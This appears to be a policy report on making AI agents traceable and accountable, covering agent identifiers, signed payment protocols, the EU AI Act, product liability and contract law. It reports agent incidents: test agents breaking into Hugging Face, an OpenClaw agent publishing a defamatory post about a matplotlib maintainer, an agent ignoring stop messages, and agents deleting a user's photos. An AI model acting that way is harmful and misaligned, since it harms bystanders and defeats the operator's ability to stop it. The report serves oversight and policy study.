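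Even large companies have this problem, despite having investigators that a gym member lacks. In 2026, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

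### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an OpenClaw agent accused of gatekeeping, is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a package for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February 2026 he rejected a small change proposed by an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the site where the project's developers work. He was following a policy that required human contributors, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, responded by publishing a post of about 1,100 words criticizing him.

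Shambaugh could see the account, the code and the blog. Willison (2026) noticed crab and lobster emoji on the profile, which suggested OpenClaw but did not indicate who owned the agent. Shambaugh could write to the agent in public, but did not know whether any person would read the message.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's statement on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In it, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent managed its own schedule, and the operator had told it to blog often so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported someone's comment, the operator usually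 replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator described the supervision as "five to ten word replies" and claimed not to have read the attack before it appeared.

After posting the link, the agent reported negative feedback to the operator, who told it only to "act more professional". The agent then kept running until six days after the attack, and the statement gives no reason for this. The operator might have learned more through a better complaint channel, but it could not have forced them to act.

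The set-up also made the operator hard to trace. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which was a sensible way to protect private data but also removed clues to the operator's identity. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw all of the agent's activity.

Outsiders cannot verify the statement. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The code change, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, which supports the first explanation. But the operator has an incentive to play down their part, and outsiders can see only the activity records on GitHub.

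Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the GitHub account became inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. To get the agent stopped, he needed a way to reach the operator but did not need the operator's name. His request probably reached the operator through publicity, but he lost much of his privacy as a result, and some of the coverage attributed invented quotations to him.

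### Disclosure and agent identifiers

The simplest measure is for an agent to disclose that it is an AI. Some laws require this, but people who aren't also given contact details have nobody to complain to. The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов*, a Russian summary of a Guardian report, describes a call to Dave Strauss, who co-owns the British restaurant Bouchon Racine and takes bookings by phone. An almost human voice said it was an AI when he asked, and he told it never to call again. The summary doesn't mention whether he learned whom it was calling for, and the software may never have passed on his complaint.

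An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's outputs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three choices for its designers: which outputs carry the label, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. The label can also link to an "agent card" with information such as the agent's permissions, past incidents and the people responsible for it. Because many people may use the same model, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents.

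The label does not have to display a name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares linking an agent to a legal identity with car licence plates, which can be traced to a driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's details and release them only to someone with a good reason. It could also forward a complaint without revealing who the operator is, which might have been enough for Shambaugh. The paper leaves open who should be able to request the details, and whether someone who has an identifier should be able to contact the agent. It also warns that attackers could steal identifiers, in which case a complaint would reach the wrong person.

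Chocron and colleagues tested a way to trace agents that carry no identifier. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, places distinctive text, such as a made-up reference code in a support message, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its language model. The company hosting the model then searches a short period of its records for the text, finds the customer's account, and can warn the customer or stop the agent. Detection was nearly perfect when operators were not trying to hide.

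A planted code could have worked in the matplotlib case, where the agent was still reading comments, although investigators might have had to ask several model companies. It would not have helped the gym member, because by the time the member noticed the lost place, Bird's agent had probably finished with the waiting list and would not have read the code.

### Signed requests and payment records

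Any program can copy a simple label, so some systems use digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how an agent signs its requests to an online shop. The shop reconstructs the signed text from the request and uses the agent's public key to check that the signature matches. Visa vets each agent before issuing it a key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent also indicates whether it is requesting product details or making a purchase, and sends data that help the shop recognise the customer.

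Payment records add evidence of what the buyer authorised. Google's AP2 uses two signed documents called mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, links the buyer's approval to the agent's purchase through a chain of signatures. Both systems limit what each company can see.

| Measure | What it proves | To whom | What remains unknown |
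|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in a message | Nothing; it is the agent's own claim | The recipient | Whose agent it is and where to complain |
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, if nobody has forged or stolen the identifier | Whoever the designers allow to see it | The operator's name, unless someone releases it; what the operator asked for |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A Visa-approved agent sent the request and nobody altered it | The shop | Whether the agent understood its operator |
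| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | The buyer approved the purchase, or limits that it satisfies | The shop and the payment companies | Whether the goods are what the buyer meant; any effect on outsiders |

### One purchase, from authorisation to dispute

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who wants a tennis racket and some balls from Tennis Warehouse for less than $300. The steps below follow this purchase, but the prices and the mistake are invented. Some details come from AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which Verifiable Intent is designed to work with.

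1. The company that supplies the buyer's payment credentials issues a signed credential tied to a key on the buyer's device. It lasts about a year and includes an email address and the last four digits of the card.
2. The agent drafts the limits, and the buyer approves them. AP2 requires a display that does not rely on a language model for this, because it treats the agent itself as a potential attacker. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, describes the approval as a biometric step, such as a fingerprint. The approval names the agent's key and lasts from 24 hours to 30 days.
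3. The agent chooses a racket for $240 and balls for $6. The shop signs the basket. The agent then signs one document for the shop, showing the goods, and another for the card network, showing the payment. Both last about five minutes, and a shared code ties them to the same basket.
4. The shop and the payment companies check the purchase against the limits and return signed receipts. PayPal, describing an earlier version of AP2, explains that card issuers can also see that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.
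5. The racket arrives in a child's size, and the buyer disputes the charge. Whoever examines the dispute collects the documents and receipts and recalculates the codes to check that they match.

The documents would show that the buyer allowed the agent to spend up to $300 at this shop and that it spent $246 there. They would be strong evidence against a buyer who claimed never to have authorised the purchase, but less useful in a dispute about the racket's size. Verifiable Intent's software enforces limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant but treats brand, colour and size only as background information, so an agent could buy the wrong racket and pass every check.

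Both systems also have a mode in which a buyer who is present approves the exact basket. An attentive buyer might then notice the size before paying.

Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, promises on Mastercard's behalf that all parties can use the record to resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". But the two specifications leave dispute resolution out of scope, and AP2 also leaves open how long anyone must keep the documents. Whether the buyer gets the $240 back would depend on the shop's returns policy, the card company's rules and consumer law.

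These records are also of little use to people who weren't part of the sale. The gym cancellation and the attack on Shambaugh involved no payment, so they would not have produced a record.

### Adoption and websites' responses

Few websites seem ready for agents that identify themselves. In May 2026, Originality.ai scanned more than three million websites for files that support the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that Google introduced and that AP2 is designed to work with. It found 26, according to PPC Land. Verifiable Intent was still a version 0.1 draft that spring.

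Agents may not be placing many orders yet. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, including 500 food orders and four rides booked by agents. Uber presumably counted only the agents it could recognise.

Some agents are hard to recognise. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found that it can pay in three ways. Two exchange structured data through Shopify or Stripe. In the third, Muse opens a web browser and types card details into the shop's form, as a person would. This works on almost any site, but the writer Brent Peterson, quoted by PPC Land, objects that it looks to shops like the spam bots they have fought for years.

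Many companies respond by keeping agents out. Delta does not let them book tickets, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block them from customer accounts, and Yelp requires a paid licence, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*. United restricts them too, including for bookings through travel agencies. It warns of unintended purchases and argues that only a human can declare at check-in that a bag contains no explosives. But its chief executive, Scott Kirby, also said, "I don't want to create another middleman." Southwest Airlines, by contrast, built a plugin that lets customers book through ChatGPT.

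Resy, a restaurant booking service, bans bots because they can refresh a page thousands of times and take every free table. The Insider reports that people at Resy said they had to block many accounts that bots were using to book 4 Charles Prime Rib, a popular New York restaurant. Restaurants had this problem before Muse. Amy Zhou, who runs operations for a New York restaurant group, told Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend* that no-shows rose from the usual 5–10% of bookings to 25% in 2023. She blamed resellers who used bots to book tables and then failed to sell the reservations.

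Blocking an account gets the operator's attention, at the latest when their next booking fails. But the operator still doesn't learn who missed out because of their agent, and that diner still has no table. Blocking may also punish a family that wanted one dinner in the same way as a reseller who booked fifty.

Other companies negotiate, such as Meta, which has agreements that let Muse shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. Amazon instead sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. A court ordered Perplexity to stop making purchases on Amazon, but an appeals court overturned the order in August 2026, and Amazon then filed an amended lawsuit. Spider's Web's *Boty nie kupią za ciebie biletów lotniczych* (2026), a Polish news report, says that Amazon has also blocked Muse from its shop.

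### Objections to identifying agents

Identifying operators can compromise their privacy. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and medical appointments creates records that describe the person almost completely, and Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that governments or providers could use such records for surveillance. In a 2025 paper, they added that reduced anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment, and concluded that linking agents to identities may not suit every use.

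Keeping the name with an intermediary partly answers this objection. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) challenges the industry's assumption that accountability requires revealing who is behind an agent, and points to a "split-knowledge" design in China's national identity system for agents. In general, split knowledge means that no single party holds everything needed to identify someone. The protection lasts only while the parties keep their pieces separate, and a government may be able to order them to combine them. Chocron and colleagues' tracing method starts a search only after someone reports harm, which avoids continuous identification, but it still relies on the model company's records.

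Identification also makes lawful agents easier to block. An agent that imitates a person may get through, so operators have a reason not to label theirs honestly. Blocking could do the most harm to people who cannot easily use a website themselves, such as some disabled customers. UA.News reports that general bot filters can already stop agents on sites that do not explicitly ban them. Signatures could help those sites admit agents they trust. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper also suggests giving agents a separate entrance to a website, with simpler pages and higher limits on use, so that operators benefit from identifying their agents. Neither idea helps when a company wants to keep its direct relationship with customers, as United does.

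Large companies could also end up deciding which agents can do business. Visa chooses which agents receive its keys. On Shopify, an agent using the Universal Commerce Protocol needs approval from Shopify and then from each shop. Manil Uppal, who works on shopping software for agents, told PPC Land that in practice this favours the largest platforms. Google and Mastercard have partly answered this concern by handing AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*. An open standard lets a small developer build a compatible agent, but shops and payment companies still decide whose keys to accept.

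Some agents will carry no identifier. An OpenClaw agent often uses a model hosted by another company, whose records can still link the agent to an account. If the model runs on the operator's own computer, no such records exist, and Chocron and colleagues exclude these agents from their method. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that companies renting out computing power could watch for large deployments, but that would miss a single agent on a home computer. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers if they can tell those agents apart from people and ordinary software.

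For many everyday harms, the service where the harm happens can help the affected person reach the operator without identifying the agent. Bird's agent presumably used his gym membership, so the gym's records may have shown whose account sent the cancellation. If the affected member had complained, staff could have used those records to contact Bird, even if the agent and its model both ran on his own computer.

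## What the law requires of companies that supply agents

The gym's records could have helped the removed member only after the agent had cancelled the booking. A law can require the provider to build certain controls into an agent before anyone uses it. The most detailed such law is the European Union's AI Act, but its main rules on human oversight don't apply until December 2027, and they may not cover an ordinary personal agent at all.

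### Laws about screens and buttons

Lawmakers already regulate interfaces. Online shops in the EU must label the final order button so that customers know they are agreeing to pay, and a customer isn't bound by the order if the label is missing. The rule relies on a person seeing the label, but an agent can press the button without its operator seeing it.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose similar rules for agents in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They examined 22 publicly available systems from product releases, open-source projects and academic papers, all of which work in several steps and use tools. Three of the researchers compared the interfaces and grouped the recurring features into six design patterns.

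| Pattern | What a law could require | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible plans and actions | A step-by-step display, during the work and afterwards | The stated reasoning may not match what the model did |
| Transfer of control | A way to pause, stop or take over | Some work may be half finished |
| Watch mode | The operator watches while the agent uses a bank or email site | People can face a screen without paying attention |
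| Custom rules | The operator's rules override the agent's power to approve its own actions | Rules may be vague, and the agent may nudge people to approve |
| Editable memory | The operator can read, correct and delete what the agent remembers | The provider may hide the option deep in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | The screen shows that the agent works in a closed-off area, and whether the barrier is intact | A poor measure may reassure people wrongly |

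The researchers would first regulate the feature that companies have the least reason to add voluntarily, which is a display of the sandbox's condition. Many products already show an agent's steps because customers like to see them, but few report on the sandbox.

That order makes sense for programmers. A beginner who has never heard of a sandbox would learn little from a light showing that the sandbox is healthy, and would probably gain more from editable memory. Operators of OpenAI's Dots have to delete the whole agent to clear its memories, so a rule requiring editable memory would force a change to the product. An inspector could check compliance in a few minutes. A stop control is also fairly easy to test. Visible reasoning is much harder to test, because an inspector can confirm that the agent displays its reasoning but not that the display is accurate.

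Feng and colleagues studied interfaces, not the people using them, so their paper has no evidence that any of the six patterns prevents harm. They recommend testing the effects on users before relying on such rules. The patterns also mainly serve the person who gives the instructions. None requires an agent to show who else an action will affect, which is what Andrew Bird needed to know.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

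The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and on deployers, its term for people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. The Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out, so agents fall under its general rules. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the amendment mainly postponed deadlines and left the core requirements unchanged.

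The table gives the current dates for the provisions that matter most here. "High-risk" is a legal category.

| Provision | What the provider must do | Which systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Supply clear instructions for use | High-risk | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 14 | Make human oversight possible | High-risk | The same dates |
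| Article 50(1) | Ensure that people know they are dealing with AI | Any that interacts directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Put a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video | Any that generates them, with exceptions | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

**Article 13** requires instructions that are complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers. They must cover the system's purpose, its known risks, the measures for human oversight and how to read its logs. For the kitchenware shop, good instructions would explain that the agent might ignore a written refund limit but cannot exceed one set in the payment service. The owner would still have to read them, and instructions supplied at the start can't describe what the agent is about to do in a particular case.

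The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closer to requiring that consequences be visible. It requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, and override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. An agent that stops after cancelling a traveller's old flight but before booking the new one leaves the traveller without a flight, which is hardly a safe state. Summer Yue's stop messages would more clearly fail the requirement, because her agent ignored them.

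The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but it doesn't specify how. A one-line warning might satisfy a lenient inspector, although people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study became more confident in wrong answers when a display looked more thorough.

Huang objects that Article 14 does not specify whether people must oversee single operations or their combined outcome. The wording does leave this open, and a provider could cite a long list of approved commands as proof of oversight. But the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a court could hold that a list of approvals does not achieve that aim.

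**Article 50(1)** already applies, and it covers low-risk agents too. It requires only that people be informed they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also call for an agent to disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting, and to identify itself to its own operator at key steps such as authorisation and reporting. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people should design it to disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

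An agent that followed these guidelines would have told Scott Shambaugh who its operator was. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A provider could argue that the wording of Article 50(1) does not require naming the operator, and the privacy objections to doing so would support that argument.

The gym member would have learned nothing even under the guidelines, because they exclude background exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person, and Bird's agent sent its cancellation to a booking system. Disclosure rules protect people who talk to an agent but not those who are only affected by what it does.

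National authorities handle most enforcement. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

### Is a personal agent high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs outside safety checks, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because the Act lists its intended use in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex III does not list restaurant bookings, shopping or household email, so Articles 13 and 14 would normally not apply to an agent sold only for those errands.

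General agents are harder to classify because their providers advertise them for almost everything. An agent that sorts a family's email can also rank job applicants, which is a listed high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as broadly useful counts as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

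Under that reading, the status of Dots would depend on whether OpenAI's instructions, advertising and terms all exclude listed uses. Many general assistants could be classified as high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with the same draft's description of the category as limited and proportionate. The final version may be narrower, but it won't bind courts.

The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, human involvement such as an approval button doesn't affect a system's classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A provider can still avoid the category by clearly and consistently excluding the listed uses. This may keep an agent away from job applications, but a household buyer then has no right under Article 14 to a working stop button.

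Older products may also be exempt for a time, because the high-risk rules apply to systems on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Providers update agents constantly, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

### The gap for personal use

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Bird was booking a class for himself, so he wouldn't have been a deployer even if he had lived in Europe.

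Whether a person is a deployer depends on the activity. The European Commission treats any activity that brings a person regular economic benefit as professional. Someone who uses the same agent to write to relatives and to answer customers of a weekend furniture business is a deployer only when using it to answer customers.

The exemption is reasonable, because deployers of high-risk systems must keep logs and assign trained people to oversee the systems, which would be unreasonable to demand of a family. But the Act doesn't clearly give those tasks to anyone else. Providers keep their own duties when their customers are private individuals, but Article 13 describes instructions for deployers, and much of Article 14 concerns what a provider must enable a deployer's staff to do. If a general agent counted as high-risk, its provider could argue that these provisions protect no one in a household,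 because a household has no deployer. The opening of Article 14 is a good answer to that argument, since it requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system effectively, whether or not they work for a deployer.

The Act is therefore least clear for the people who most need a provider's help. To learn what an agent's controls do, a private operator can usually rely only on what the screen shows, while a company that buys an agent may have a lawyer and a technician to ask.

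### Liability for a defective agent

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets injured people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Because it is a directive, people will rely on the national laws that put it into effect.

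Suppose a private operator asks a newly released agent to tidy a computer, and it permanently deletes 15 years of family photographs, as happened to a user in Wang and colleagues' collection. A claim would go through roughly these steps:

1. **The damage has to count.** The directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, so the photographs qualify. If the operator can restore them from a backup at no cost, there may be no financial loss to claim.
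2. **The agent has to be defective.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers its design, its instructions, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users.
3. **The defect has to have caused the loss.** The operator must normally prove this, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the case is too technical to prove in the ordinary way and a defect is likely.

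Warnings and controls matter mostly at the second step. A provider that advertises an agent to beginners can foresee that they will not recognise a dangerous command. A preview that hides the deletion or a stop button that doesn't work could therefore help prove a defect. The directive's preamble states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the provider by itself.

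The effect of an approval request on liability is less clear. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so a provider might argue that an injured operator was partly to blame for clicking "Allow". The operator could reply that the request was incomprehensible. Providers therefore have a reason to write clearer requests, but also to add requests mainly to shift blame.

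The directive leaves out most of the losses that agents have caused so far. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, and damage to property or private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the journalist whose agent spent $31 on eggs would have no claim. PocketOS would have no claim either, because the data it lost was business data. A lost place in a pilates class doesn't count as damage, and an embarrassing email counts only if it causes a medically recognised psychological injury.

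An agent already on the market by 9 December still falls under the older rules, which were written with physical goods in mind. A substantially modified version, however, may count as a new product. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Singapore, the UK, China and the United States

Singapore published a framework specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.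 Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that the government updated the framework in May.

The framework covers more stages of an agent's use than Article 14 does, because it includes limits set before the work starts as well as continuous monitoring. Huang acknowledges this but argues that the framework still depends on someone spotting a risky action or a good moment to intervene. That would do little to help with the vending business that gradually went broke by giving discounts. The framework also does little for a person who runs an agent at home, because it addresses organisations that deploy agents.

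In the UK, guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are as responsible for how an AI agent treats customers as they would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. However, businesses that break the existing law it explains can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

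Most of the guidance concerns businesses that use agents to serve customers, but one example concerns a company that provides consumers with an agent to find the cheapest deal. The CMA expects the company to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranked the results and any links with suppliers. Meta advertises Muse in the UK for finding cheaper energy and has agreements with retailers, so a British operator should be able to learn whether a recommendation comes from a partner. Such a disclosure would also alert the operator to offers the agent never looked at, which no activity record would show.

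The guidance has much less on whether a customer can follow an agent's actions. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from a forum of four British regulators (the DRCF), warns that users may struggle to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost at the same time.

China relies more on binding rules, but those that apply to agents address only parts of the problem. Since September 2025, online services have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's hidden data. As with Article 50, people can learn from the labels that AI produced something, but not what an agent did with their account. The central government's restrictions on OpenClaw in state agencies and banks limit who may use the agent but don't require its makers to improve its controls.

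The United States has no general federal law on agents' interfaces. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, so it could bring a case against a company that falsely advertised that its agent asks users to approve every purchase. It is unclear how far the FTC will go. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, the AI tool that had written false reviews, after the Trump administration told it to reconsider orders that burden AI development.

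Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not make these companies liable in every case.

An older uniform law on electronic transactions, which nearly every state has adopted, comes closer to requiring a preview. It lets individuals avoid the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with another party's automated system if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it, provided they promptly report the mistake and return what they received. This gives online shops a reason to show a confirmation screen but doesn't prescribe its design. The law fits personal agents poorly because the agent works for the buyer and often makes the mistake itself.

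| Measure | Binding? | Who has to act | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | Providers | That they are dealing with AI |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | How the system works and how to stop it |
| EU Commission guidelines | No | Providers and deployers | Whom an agent is acting for |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national law | Manufacturers | Evidence about a defect, after a loss |
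| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Depends on the organisation |
| UK consumer law | Yes; the CMA's guidance is not | Businesses dealing with consumers | Facts they need for a purchase |
| China's labelling rules | Yes | Online services | That AI generated the content |
| US law against deceptive practices | Yes | Businesses | Whether advertised controls exist, if the FTC brings a case |

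### Should previews, records and stop controls be compulsory?

None of these measures plainly requires the provider of a household agent to show what an action will do, record it and offer a reliable way to stop it. Competition may not produce such controls either. Feng and colleagues warn that developers can remove a useful control for convenience, because the version without it does better in a comparison test, or under market pressure, since an agent that asks the user nothing looks faster in an advertisement. Buyers also have trouble comparing safety, because 25 of the 30 leading agents in an index Huang cites disclosed no internal safety evaluation.

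The case for a law is strongest where the loss falls on strangers, because operators and providers have little reason to keep a question that protects someone else. The removed gym member wasn't a customer of either company involved in Bird's agent, so they could not have taken their business elsewhere.

The main objection to compulsory previews is that people would ignore them, since a question before every action would make approval fatigue worse. This objection is weaker against records and stop controls, which don't interrupt anyone, although a full record of someone's email and shopping is a privacy risk.

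A second objection is that laws lock companies into existing designs. If a law passed a few years ago had required a person to approve each command, providers could still be bound by it, even though Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did in the company's own experiment.

Lawmakers can reduce that risk by prescribing a result and leaving the design to the provider. For example, a regulator could ask 100 first-time users to stop an agent halfway through a booking, then count how many succeed within 30 seconds and can then tell which steps are complete. A provider could pass with a button, a spoken command or something not yet invented. Feng and colleagues suggest that the institutes and companies that already test AI models could check interfaces too. Such tests would cost money, which would burden a small developer more than Meta.

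A rule requiring previews should be narrower. It could cover payments above a limit the operator chooses, permanent deletions, and actions that take something from another person. The last category is the hardest to enforce, because an agent has to recognise that a booking belongs to somebody else. If it can't tell, the rule could require it to leave existing bookings alone.

Open-source tools are harder to regulate. The AI Act generally exempts open-source systems, but not from Article 50, as the European Commission confirms. However, the guidelines exclude components that are not AI systems in themselves. The makers of a program like OpenClaw, which needs someone else's model to work, might claim that exclusion, though a program that sends messages and makes bookings looks like more than a component. The Product Liability Directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial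 activity. Even if a law applied, anyone who can edit the code could remove a compulsory stop button from their own copy.

This weakens the case for regulation less than it seems to, because most people who can edit the code don't need the button. Beginners are more likely to use a finished product such as Muse or Dots, or a paid service that a company has built on open-source software, and a regulator can find the company behind either one. It is harder to regulate someone like the operator of MJ Rathbun, who runs free software anonymously and lets it write to strangers. A rule for suppliers would hardly affect that person, so the law would have to apply to them as an operator.

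## What the person or small organisation giving the instruction is responsible for

Liability, a legal duty to pay for a harm, can apply directly to operators like MJ Rathbun's. It can give them a reason to care about losses that strangers would otherwise bear.

Liability works poorly when most victims never claim. In the earlier example, the operator had no selfish reason to accept an approval request that cost 25 cents, because a stranger bore $195 of a possible $200 loss. If strangers recovered that money in one case out of ten, the request would be worth just under 20 cents to the operator, who would still switch it off. Keeping it on would be worthwhile for the operator only if strangers recovered their money in more than 13% of cases. The removed gym member did not know there was anyone to claim from.

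Liability also can't make operators avoid a harm they had no way of foreseeing. An operator who first learns of the damage from a lawyer's letter can compensate the victim but is too late to stop the agent.

### When an agent's order binds its operator

In the United States, the main law on automated orders is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, two automated systems can form a contract even if no person knew what the systems were doing. In an example from the Act's official comments, a computer orders goods when stock runs low, and its owner is bound as if she had typed the order herself.

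The drafters were mainly thinking of programs that follow preset rules, although they acknowledged in their comments that more autonomous ones might appear. No court appears to have decided how the Act applies to an agent that misreads an everyday request.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, takes a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to carry out that action, even if the outcome was unexpected or the user did not know about the individual steps.

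Article 8, an optional provision, softens this: the other party can't rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The test is what a reasonable user would have expected, but UNCITRAL's guide accepts that users may not readily understand technical information about a system. That should help a non-specialist who received a long manual, though not if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

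In April 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted rules for consumers who use "digital assistants". They are not law either, though Twigg-Flesner, who helped to write them, recommends them as a template for the UK in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires the supplier of an assistant to let consumers confirm its actions, object to them or opt out entirely before a contract is made. Article 22 limits when an assistant's action binds the consumer if it departs from what the consumer could reasonably expect.

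At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this is fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Her concern is reasonable, because a shop that has packed and posted an order can't tell from it whether the assistant followed the buyer's instructions.

### The right to escape an error

Section 10 of the US Act lets individuals cancel a mistaken order if an automated system gave them no chance to correct it. Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, covers only an individual's own error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as a shop's automated checkout. The right applies only if the individual hasn't used or benefited from the goods, and a contract can't remove it.

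A confirmation screen protects the seller from such cancellations, but the rule assumes the buyer is looking at the screen. If the buyer's own agent misreads the quantity and clicks "Confirm", the agent made the error, and under the official comments the right to cancel does not cover machine errors.

Someone who uses an agent can still benefit from section 10 in a few situations. One is when the agent hands over control at the checkout and the buyer mistypes the quantity, because the buyer is then dealing directly with the seller's system. The section also covers machine errors when the two sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting them. If the buyer followed the procedure and the seller did not, the buyer can avoid an order containing an error that the seller's check would have caught.

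The section can also count against a small firm. If a shop's chatbot takes orders without repeating them back, customers have a right to undo their typing errors, and the shop can't exclude that right in its terms.

### An agent orders 100 dishes instead of 10

Suppose the owner of the kitchenware shop asks her agent to order ten glass dishes at $18 each from a wholesaler's automated site. The agent orders 100, so the order comes to $1,800 instead of $180. The legal result depends on what caused the mistake.

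| How the order became 100 | US Act, section 10 | UNCITRAL Article 8, where enacted |
|---|---|---|
| The owner mistypes the number on the wholesaler's site | She can cancel if the site gave her no chance to correct it | Does not apply to typing errors |
| The owner mistypes the number in a message to her agent | Probably no right to cancel, because she was not dealing with the wholesaler's system | Probably no help, because the agent did what she asked |
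| The owner asks for 10 and the agent orders 100 | No right to cancel, unless the wholesaler skipped an agreed check | She can escape if she could not have expected it and the wholesaler should have known |
| The owner asks for "some more" and the agent orders 100 | The same | A weaker case, because she left the number to the agent |

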